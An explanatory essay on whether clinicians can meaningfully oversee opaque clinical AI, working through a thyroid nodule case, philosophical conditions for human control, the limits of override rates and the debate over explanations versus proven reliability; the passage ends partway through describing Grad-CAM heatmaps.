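# Meaningful human oversight of opaque AI in clinical decisions, and training as a means to secure it

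## Clinical AI and the clinician who is asked to check it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform or make a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment choice for a patient. In machine learning, an algorithm derives rules from past cases, such as scans with known diagnoses, instead of a developer writing them by hand. The software makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a clinician who reviews its output before anyone acts on it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. The clinician accepts, rejects or revises the software's output instead of working out a diagnosis or writing a message from scratch.

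### What appears on the screen

How much a reviewer can check depends on the kind of system. Image analysis software rates or marks a medical picture. For example, it can take an ultrasound image of the thyroid, a gland in the neck where small lumps called nodules are common, and rate how suspicious a nodule looks. The clinician sees the image and the rating, but not which features of the image produced the rating. Older programs used features that people had chosen in advance. Deep learning, the method behind most current image software, learns its own features from the raw picture, as Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. These may not match the features a doctor would look for, such as an irregular margin. The reviewer does have the advantage of being able to read the same picture independently.

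Clinicians have less to check a risk score against. A typical score runs inside the electronic health record and estimates the chance that a hospital patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It combines laboratory results, vital signs and other entries, and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. The nurse or doctor sees a number or an alert, but not how the entries were combined, and often not the reasoning behind the threshold, which trades missed cases against false alarms. They can't tell whether the score is right by looking at the patient, because it predicts something that has not happened yet. Even afterwards the answer may be unclear. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, point out that when an alert leads to treatment that prevents the bad outcome, the prediction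 looks wrong in the data even though the alert worked as intended.

The third kind is large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A doctor describes a case and the model returns a list of possible diagnoses, usually with reasons for each. This output contains far more information than a rating or a number, but Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent answers can leave out a critical alternative, build on a false premise in the question, or sound more certain than they should. They also warn that the answers give little indication of where a statement came from. The omission is the hardest of these problems to catch, because the doctor has to think of the missing diagnosis unaided.

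### How widely clinicians use it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko reports that the list held 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them and cardiology, the next largest field, for 154. Mesko adds that no authorised device uses a language model. This seems to conflict with UpDoc (2026), in which the Californian company announced in June that the FDA had cleared its software, which uses language models to deal with patients directly. The list may lag, because according to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, a device whose decision summary is published too late for one update is added in the next.

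The list also leaves out much of what clinicians use. In *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note that hospitals often develop their own emergency-department risk scores and that the generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product. Both are often not regulated as medical devices. Surveys cover some of this use. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported using AI for at least one task in their practice. (The headline figure of 81% also counts those who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) Most of that use is for paperwork and reading, and only 17% of physicians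 reported using AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Regulators can authorise a device even if no one has shown that it benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Three of the 1,357 had studies that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A clinician deciding how far to trust a product will therefore often find figures on its accuracy but nothing on patient outcomes.

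### Opacity from complexity and opacity from secrecy

An AI system is opaque when its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity, and writers on medical AI still use her distinction. A company or state may keep the workings secret, the user may lack the technical knowledge to read them, or their size and form may make them impossible for even an expert to follow.

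Secrecy and complexity are easy to confuse because both leave the user unable to see how a system works, but a secret system can be simple. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper that takes the distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, cites a program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect the program because it is proprietary, yet its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. A hospital risk score could likewise be a short formula that the vendor declines to publish.

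Publishing every detail of a model would not remove the opacity that comes from its complexity. A neural network turns an image into a rating through a very large number of small numerical steps, and a doctor with the complete list of steps would understand no better why a particular nodule received its rating. Burrell, whose explanation *Data over dialogue* (2025) applies to medicine, attributes this to a mismatch between optimisation over a great many variables at once and reasoning on a human scale. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) further distinguishes training opacity from inference opacity. Training opacity concerns how the learning process produced the model, which can change with tiny differences in the training data or even in the order of the cases. Inference opacity concerns how the finished model gets from one patient's data to one output, and this is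 the kind that a reviewing clinician meets.

Each source of opacity has a different remedy. A law or a purchasing contract can end secrecy by forcing disclosure. Disclosure does little about complexity, which the developer would have to reduce by building a simpler model that may be less accurate. Teaching most directly addresses Burrell's remaining source, the user's lack of technical knowledge. A doctor can learn what an alert threshold is, but this doesn't make the network behind the alert any easier to understand. A product can also be opaque for several of these reasons at once. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's observation, in an August 2026 discussion paper, that many generative AI devices run on another company's model, with limited information about that model's training data or design. The device's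 manufacturer may then know little more about the model than the doctor does.

### Arrangements of review

Hospitals place the human check at different points. In the arrangement engineers call human-in-the-loop, a person reviews each output and decides whether to use it before it affects care. Radiology mostly works this way. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a 2026 review, radiologists read and edit what the software produces before it enters the patient's official record.

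Under human-on-the-loop review, the system acts first. Poursoltan and colleagues at the University of California San Diego give the example of a model that starts outreach to high-risk patients by itself, after which staff review the cases it flags and a sample of the rest. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the term somewhat differently, to mean watching a low-risk system as it runs and stepping in when something looks wrong. Under either definition, the check protects a patient only if someone notices the error while it can still be corrected.

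A health system can also supervise AI in aggregate, with nobody reviewing most individual cases, a configuration that Poursoltan and colleagues call automated. The AI handles routine work and passes on cases that meet preset criteria. The health system tracks how often the AI passes cases on, how much work is left for staff and what happens to the patients. If the results are bad, the health system can narrow the AI's task, or pause or withdraw the AI. Such delegation can extend to treatment. UpDoc says that its software adjusts the insulin dose of a patient with diabetes without an appointment, within limits that a physician has approved, so the physician approves the limits but not each change of dose. Aggregate supervision does little for a patient whose case has just gone wrong, but it can reveal a pattern of errors that no clinician would notice from one case at a time.

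Reviewing every output takes time and demands more of staff than any other arrangement. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who recommend it for clinical decision support, concede that it may slow decisions in an emergency. It also depends the most on how an individual clinician responds to a machine's suggestion.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 guide for healthcare facilities, includes the clinician's own judgement in that evidence. AHRQ associates the bias particularly with time pressure and heavy workload. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Doctors who distrust every output fall short of this goal, as do those who trust every output.

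Poursoltan and colleagues observe that if doctors follow a risk score nearly every time, they may be relying on it appropriately or too much, and the record of agreement looks the same in both cases. Disagreement does not prove careful review either. Their paper cites a study in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the AI had the correct answer and the human had made the error.

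Clinicians may also place more trust in a less accurate model. *LLM evaluation for thyroid nodule assessment* compared language models that are no longer current. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but the clinicians gave their highest ratings to DeepSeek-R1's recommendations. Only one surgeon and one endocrinologist did the rating, so the study illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

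### The thyroid nodule

Toro-Tobon and colleagues open their article with a case from ordinary practice. An endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. The endocrinologist must decide which reading to act on.

Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care. The next step would normally be a biopsy, in which a doctor draws cells from the nodule with a fine needle, and an unclear result can lead to surgery. Most thyroid nodules are benign and many thyroid cancers grow slowly, according to ENT & Audiology News in its account of the 2026 British consensus statement on thyroid nodules. Doctors therefore try to treat only the few nodules that need it.

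Overriding the flag also creates work for the endocrinologist, who must document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure a patient who may have heard that a computer suspects cancer. If the algorithm turns out to be right, the patient suffers from a late diagnosis and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay. Accepting the flag is therefore easier for the endocrinologist, whichever reading is correct.

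The software's flag alone is little basis for deciding on a biopsy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 nodules are cancers, and that the software flags 90% of the cancers and, wrongly, 20% of the benign nodules. It will flag 45 cancers and 190 benign nodules, so about 19% of flagged nodules are malignant. But if the endocrinologist's examination has already put this nodule's chance of cancer at 1%, the same flag raises it to only about 4%, provided that the software's errors are unrelated to the features that reassured the doctor. Whether 4% justifies a biopsy depends on how much worse a delayed cancer diagnosis is than a needless biopsy. The calculation also requires the software's error rates in patients like this one, which the on-screen rating does not include.

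We also can't assume that the endocrinologist is right. *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on a trial of AI in thyroid ultrasound, stresses that diagnostic performance varies widely with the operator's experience and scanning technique. The FDA has cleared six AI platforms for assessing thyroid nodules, and Cipriano (2026), in *AI tools expand in thyroid cancer diagnosis*, reports published studies in which such tools did as well as less experienced physicians or better. That is weak evidence of how they compare with an experienced specialist. The software may also favour the opposite decision from the one it favours in this case. *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used data from several centres to examine it as a way to spare patients unnecessary biopsies. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026),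 AI systems alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same systems on some complex reasoning tasks, so a doctor's corrections can make a result worse.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues believe this policy shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In this case, the endocrinologist fully complies with the policy by looking at the flag and making a choice, but the patient may still have a needless biopsy or an untreated cancer. When does this clinician's review protect the patient?

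## What separates meaningful oversight from a signature

The endocrinologist's review protects the patient if the endocrinologist can detect a faulty output, correct it and answer for the decision. Researchers and regulators call this meaningful or effective oversight. Under nominal oversight, a person is formally responsible for the review but lacks what they need to change the outcome. In both cases, the medical record may show a clinician's name next to the software's output.

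*Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* Viewpoint (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), argues that human-in-the-loop review of medical AI offers more symbolic reassurance than protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning the output. Whether that criticism applies to a particular hospital depends on what a reviewer needs for meaningful oversight. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and doctors have drawn up lists of conditions that partly overlap.

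### Tracking and tracing

The philosophical idea of meaningful oversight comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out to supply one. It starts from the point that being present is not enough for control. Someone whose only task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but lacks both the information and the options to influence what happens.

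The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible for an action if the process by which they decided responds to reasons and is their own. A decision driven by a severe phobia doesn't respond to reasons, and one produced by brainwashing isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this theory by treating the machine as part of the process by which people decide. They call the two adapted conditions tracking and tracing.

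A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is whether the output would have changed accordingly if the facts had been different. One example of failure is an image classifier that could tell wolves from huskies only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Thyroid software could fail in the same way if most of the cancers in its training data came from one hospital's scanner. It would do well in tests at that hospital and then flag harmless cysts on any image from the same type of machine.

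The reasons matter as well as the facts. Whoever sets the threshold for a flag decides how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons should count, and allow for those of designers or lawmakers as well as users. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, call a choice of purpose, threshold, population or priority an "unclaimed decision" when no one clearly takes responsibility for justifying it to the public. An example would be a thyroid threshold that the vendor set by default and the hospital never examined.

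Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Because no one person has both kinds of understanding, the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it. The same thing could happen with the thyroid tool if the developer's engineers know it performs badly on cysts but regard biopsies as the doctor's business, while the endocrinologist accepts responsibility for the biopsy but has never heard of this weakness.

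Responsibility can also depend on what someone did or failed to do earlier. A pilot who discovers in an emergency that the cockpit systems rule out the right manoeuvre may be to blame for not checking them before take-off. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed in their duties, the responsibility is theirs. Similarly, when a doctor has no chance to check a flag during a short appointment, whoever bought the software or planned the clinic may be at fault.

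With clinical decision support, unlike with a weapon, the doctor usually acts last. How much control this gives the doctor depends on how the hospital has connected the software. Some programs give the doctor a statement to consider, while others collect patient data by themselves and write the result into the health record. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians that applies tracking and tracing to decision support, takes tracking to mean that a system can adjust its behaviour to moral or factual input. With such a system, the endocrinologist could enter the finding of a cyst, or the patient's wish to avoid surgery, and see the recommendation change. Software that reads only the image cannot do this, so the endocrinologist has to take that information into account instead. The tracking condition therefore applies to the doctor and the software together.

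Doctors can lose this role even if no rule takes it away. As a system's reputation grows, the burden of proof may shift to the clinician who departs from its advice. That may be acceptable where good evidence shows that following the system in this setting serves patients better than the alternatives, provided that clinician and patient still discuss the remaining risks. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, want firmer protection for the doctor's role. They derive five requirements for meaningful human control in medicine: the primacy of clinical judgement, a ban on forced automation, traceable and explainable outputs, openness with patients, and clinical authority that stays with the clinician. But they also consider it a professional failing to reject a tool of proven benefit without justification, so the endocrinologist could not use the primacy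 of judgement as a reason to ignore good evidence about the software.

### What the reviewer needs

Tracking and tracing describe a whole system of people and machines, and are hard to apply to a single doctor at a screen. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person doing the overseeing. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that the overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

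Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. If the endocrinologist rejects the flag but the hospital's computer books the biopsy anyway, rejecting it was a pseudo-option. An unattractive option still counts as real, so the paperwork and legal exposure that come with overriding the flag do not remove the endocrinologist's causal power.

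Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect. For the thyroid flag, it would include what the doctor saw on the ultrasound, how often the software wrongly flags cysts, and what happens after an override.

People have self-control in this sense if they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. This requires sustained attention, which severe lack of sleep can destroy, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. An endocrinologist may know everything about the software and still fail to meet this condition at the end of a long list of scans.

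The remaining condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. Someone with no motivation to do the job fails this condition, and so does someone with a conflicting interest, such as a doctor who orders a biopsy mainly to avoid being sued.

In Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen list what clinicians need to oversee medical AI specifically: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, uses the term "cognitive space" instead of time. The term is useful because a doctor with a few minutes to check an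 output may still be too occupied with other patients to think about it.

| What is needed | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Sterz and colleagues | Van de Sande and co-authors | For the thyroid nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Tracing: someone understands what the system can do | Epistemic access | Knowledge of the system | How often the software flags cysts in patients like this one |
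| Time | Not listed | Not a condition, but time pressure weakens epistemic access and causal power | Time to assess outputs | A chance to look at the nodule again before deciding |
| Attention | Tracing: people are psychologically able to do their part | Self-control | Not listed | A doctor alert enough to make use of the second look |
| Authority | Not listed | Part of causal power | Authority to challenge recommendations | Freedom to decline the biopsy without a superior's permission |
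| Means to intervene | Tracking: the outcome changes when the reasons change | Causal power | Practical ability to intervene | A rejection that actually stops the biopsy |
| Motive | Tracing: someone knows that others may hold them to account | Fitting intentions | Not listed | A choice for the patient's sake, whatever the paperwork |

The last row matters most for the thyroid case. A hospital could satisfy all four of van de Sande's conditions and the endocrinologist might still order a needless biopsy because accepting the flag is easier. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to have opposing effects. People who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if they fear their explanation will look weak. Sterz and colleagues also observe that the human-oversight article of the EU AI Act contains little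 that corresponds to fitting intentions.

Van de Sande and co-authors usefully tell the hospital what to do. They want it to secure the conditions for meaningful oversight at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, instead of relying on individual vigilance. A hospital can give clinicians time and authority through a rota or a policy. It has less direct influence over clinicians' motives, although it decides how much trouble an override causes them.

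These lists rest more on argument than on measurement. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that linking practical factors to their conditions will take considerable empirical research, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) still describes the conditions for effective oversight as "yet to be understood". The theory also cannot be disproved if epistemic access means knowing enough to achieve the aim, because after any missed error a critic can conclude that the doctor did not know enough. The conditions are more useful before anything has gone wrong, because a hospital that allows no time for review, or gives no one the authority to reject an output, can expect its review to fail.

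### Catching errors and keeping someone answerable

Oversight serves two purposes, which writers on the subject often conflate. One is to catch the system's errors before they harm anyone. The other is to ensure that a person can explain the decision to the patient and take responsibility for it.

Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness entirely by the first purpose, as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways to achieve it, each more demanding than the last. The first is for the human to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is for the human to detect individual errors and override them. The third is appropriate reliance, to the point where human and AI together do better than either would alone.

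A hospital can keep someone answerable without catching errors. If an endocrinologist signs off several hundred AI readings a day with no time to look at the images, the patient knows whom to blame, but the signature does not prevent errors. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. This arrangement is also unfair to the doctor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may struggle to enforce responsibility not based on actual control.

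A good safety record does not show that anyone is answerable. A second program might check the first and withhold most of its false flags. Fewer patients would have needless biopsies, even though no clinician had judged any of the withheld cases. But if the program withheld a correct flag and a cancer grew for a year, the vendor might blame the hospital's settings, the hospital might blame the vendor, and the patient would find nobody who could explain the decision. The average patient would still be better off than under the overworked endocrinologist.

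Sterz and colleagues appear to deny that these purposes can be achieved separately. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. The disagreement is largely about the word "responsible". They count people as responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so the endocrinologist who signs hundreds of unread results is not responsible. A hospital policy or a court may use a different standard, and Sterz and colleagues warn against equating their definition with legal ones. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 framework for medical responsibility, objects to this gap between formal and real responsibility and advises regulators not to allocate responsibility "simply by placing a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway".

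Even full moral responsibility would not guarantee that a doctor catches every error, since some cysts look like cancers to a rested and well-informed specialist. And assigning responsibility to doctors who have no real options may not be enough to make them feel it. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. However, the study measured how people felt about a drone, and doctors with professional duties to a patient may feel differently.

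### Should clinicians keep accountability for treatment?

As AI gets better at diagnosis, catching errors becomes a weaker reason to keep a doctor involved. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School therefore rest their case on the other purpose of oversight. Their 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), accepts that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. They argue that treatment is different because it has no single correct answer, and someone has to choose which risks a particular patient should accept. Trials and guidelines reflect the populations studied, and many patients have other illnesses, difficult social circumstances or goals that the trials did not measure. "Deviating from the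 technically correct answer is often good medicine", they write, and they argue that the person who answers for the deviation must be a clinician, who will weigh the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.

The Los Angeles Times' *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), an essay by physicians, describes an AI symptom checker that found a heart rhythm abnormality in a retired teacher and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher arrived frightened and convinced that only one course was correct. Conversation revealed that the teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring, which also had good evidence behind them, suited those goals better. The physicians did not think the AI was wrong about the heart but, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, it had tracked the medical facts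 and missed the patient's reasons.

The thyroid patient could face a similar choice. A 4% chance of cancer may be tolerable to someone who dreads surgery but unbearable to someone whose parent died of the disease. Improving the software's image analysis would not settle which of them should have the biopsy.

But the argument does not show that doctors choose treatments better than AI does. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models outperforming physicians in treatment recommendations and in managing chronic conditions, including diabetes and breast cancer. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a *JAMA* Viewpoint predicting that, in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI. Two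 of the Viewpoint's authors, the chief executive of Curai Health and the founder of Khosla Ventures, have a business interest in that outcome. The prediction is still a serious challenge, because a doctor who changes a good plan for the worse harms the patient even if the doctor willingly takes responsibility afterwards. The teacher's case is not decisive either, because a program could ask about the grandchildren that the symptom checker did not know about.

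Parsons and Rodman's point about having something to lose is also weaker than it looks. A stake in the outcome does change how people decide, but it may make their decisions worse. The endocrinologist's fear of liability for a missed cancer is a stake, and it favours a needless biopsy. The clinician Parsons and Rodman mention, who expects to see the patient again and wants to preserve the relationship, has a better kind of stake, but a specialist who meets the patient once does not have it.

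Someone must still bring the patient's goals into the decision and answer for the result, but it is less clear that this person must always be the treating clinician. Tracing requires only that someone in the chain of design and use understands the system and accepts being answerable. That could be the physician who approves the limits within which software may adjust insulin. The law professor Nicholson Price thinks that current oversight already relies too much on individual clinicians, according to the summary of his argument in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) takes both sides to some extent. Its framework with the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that fit the patient's goals, TechTarget reports. A later AMA framework addresses how different parties should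 bear responsibility when AI is used in care, according to Muoio's *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (2026).

Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician really owns a decision only if the clinician still reasons about it. Their argument gives no grounds for calling doctors accountable for AI treatment plans they approve without thinking them through.

### Signs that oversight is nominal

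Yu suggests judging a safeguard by whether it works under the conditions in which it has to protect the patient. For clinician review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists three conditions that make it nominal: clinicians who cannot reliably detect errors, too little time to examine the outputs, and too many automatic recommendations. Together with the lists above, these suggest what an inspector could look for in a clinic:

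- Clinicians approve results faster than anyone could read them.
- A rejected output takes effect anyway, because the next step has already started.
- Clinicians cannot say what the software is meant for, or how often it is wrong in patients like theirs.
- Rejecting an output takes a written justification, while accepting it takes one click.
- Nobody knows where to report a suspected fault or who could switch the software off.
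- Nobody can name the person who chose the threshold.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A quick approval may be reasonable when the image is plainly normal and the doctor has already read it, but a rejection that has no effect is harder to justify.

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject. A very low rate does not show whether reviewers are relying on the AI appropriately or trusting it too much. Hospitals will still be tempted to use this measure because it is simpler and easy to obtain. Poursoltan and colleagues list overrides among the review behaviour that a health system can record.

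The override rate combines two quantities that a hospital needs to know separately. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong answer. If the software gives only yes-or-no answers and is wrong in a share *e* of cases, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

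Two reviewers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose the software gets 20 of 1,000 readings wrong, and two reviewers each override 20 readings, a rate of 2%. The first overrides 18 wrong readings and 2 correct ones, which leaves 4 errors. The second overrides 20 correct readings, which leaves 40 errors, twice as many as the software would have made unaided.

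Overrides also don't show when the doctor and the software make the same mistake. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and others on this "false confirmation", in which clinicians uncritically accept an AI output that agrees with their own first assessment. Estimates of how often this happens ranged from 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system were.

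Once a hospital knows how often its software is wrong, it can use the override rate to calculate the largest share of errors its reviewers could have caught, because each override corrects at most one error. In every 1,000 nodules, the hypothetical thyroid software described earlier makes 195 errors, wrongly flagging 190 benign nodules and missing 5 cancers. If reviewers override only 2% of its readings, they have caught at most 20 of those errors, or about 10%. The software's error rate is difficult to measure because it requires confirmed diagnoses, and when an endocrinologist rightly spares a patient a biopsy, the hospital has no tissue sample to confirm that the nodule was benign.

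## Whether a clinician must understand how the system reached its answer

Philosophers and doctors agree that a reviewer needs to know something about the system, but they disagree about whether this includes the reasons behind a particular output. The endocrinologist may need to know why the software flagged this nodule, or only how often such flags are right. If clinicians need the reasons, hospitals should avoid most current image software, because nobody can fully explain its ratings.

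### The demand for reasons

A doctor can ask a colleague how they reached a second opinion, and the answer may reveal a mistake. For example, a radiologist might call a thyroid nodule suspicious because of bright specks that look like calcium. An endocrinologist who has viewed the nodule from several angles might be confident that the specks are harmless crystals in a cyst. If software gives only a rating, the endocrinologist has nothing specific to dispute.

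*Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) bases its objection on what doctors owe their patients. It argues that proper care requires a doctor to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment, and that care is otherwise less effective and less respectful of the patient's dignity. A doctor who can say only that the computer flagged a nodule fails this standard.

The argument is directed at doctors who adopt an output without understanding the reasons for it. It has less force against an endocrinologist who treats the system's flag as a prompt to look again, sees an irregular margin and orders a biopsy for that reason. But a nurse given a sepsis score often can't check it in a similar way.

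### The case for proven reliability

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also acted on plausible explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because of a theory about how cancer recurs, which clinical trials later showed to be false. On this view, careful testing is a better basis for action than a convincing explanation, and a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because doctors can understand it may harm patients.

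Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a theoretical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they cannot follow the process. If a program reliably calculates chemotherapy doses, for example, hospital staff are justified in believing the next dose it gives. Evidence of reliability can come from several places:

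- tests of the program against known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result is merely an artefact of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also point out that doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding how the machines work.

In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study covering 24 countries, one intensive-care physician said they would be comfortable using an unexplained system if evidence showed that it worked. Another compared clinical AI to the monitors used in anaesthesia, whose patented algorithms reduce a patient's brain activity to a single number. But this physician added that a skilled anaesthetist can also look at the raw brain trace and form an opinion. The monitor is therefore a better precedent for software whose output doctors can check independently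 than for software they must trust.

The comparison with drugs also makes most clinical AI look better supported than it is. Lunde's search found studies of patient outcomes for hardly any authorised devices, so doctors usually lack the kind of evidence that justified prescribing aspirin. Software that is reliable in one hospital may not be reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

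Even a reliable result doesn't tell the doctor what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to prevent an infection. Others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and put the baby's safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore consider reliability necessary but not sufficient for acting on an output, and want doctors to stay involved. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of their arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They began with this gap between believing an output and acting on it.

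### The patient who may be an exception

A doctor cannot tell from a system's average accuracy whether a particular patient is an exception. Suppose the thyroid software classifies 90% of nodules correctly. It could be correct for 95% of ordinary nodules but only 45% of an unusual type that makes up a tenth of the total. An endocrinologist who knows only the average would trust the software equally for both types, even though it does slightly worse than a coin toss on the unusual type.

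Defenders of reliability can reply that the developer should measure accuracy separately for the unusual type. That works if the developer has thought of that type and has enough cases to test. But a patient also has an age, a medical history and a scan from a particular machine, and few test sets contain many patients who match on all of these. Doctors' judgement has the same weakness. They often treat people who differ from the patients in clinical trials, and they can't always say what they are basing a decision on. The objection explains why a doctor with information that the software lacks would want to know what the software took into account, but it doesn't show that doctors judge exceptions better than software does.

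Both sides cite the same example, a neural network trained to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This matched the data, because hospitals typically sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have denied it to patients with asthma whose survival depended on it.

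Critics of opaque systems point out that a doctor who could see asthma lowering the score would have recognised the danger immediately. With a simpler model, developers could also correct the weight given to asthma. Defenders reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under the usual treatment, and that the mistake would have been using it for a different decision. Anyone who knew which outcome the network had learned to predict, and how hospitals had treated the patients in its data, could have avoided that mistake without knowing how it calculated the score.

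The defenders are right that this knowledge would have been enough, but someone would still have had to think of asthma among the many facts about a patient. A visible list of reasons makes that much easier, though whether software can supply a trustworthy list is a separate question.

### How software produces a heatmap or a list of variables

An explanation here is information shown with an output to indicate why the system produced it. Most explanations of opaque systems are post hoc: a separate method generates them for a model that already exists. For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the result.

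Grad-CAM is one of the most widely used heatmap methods. An image network contains many filters, each of which has learned to respond to some pattern and produces a coarse grid showing where in the picture that pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and averages the answers into one weight per grid. It then combines the grids:

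heat at a location = the larger of 0 and (*w*₁ × *A*₁ + *w*₂ × *A*₂ + …)

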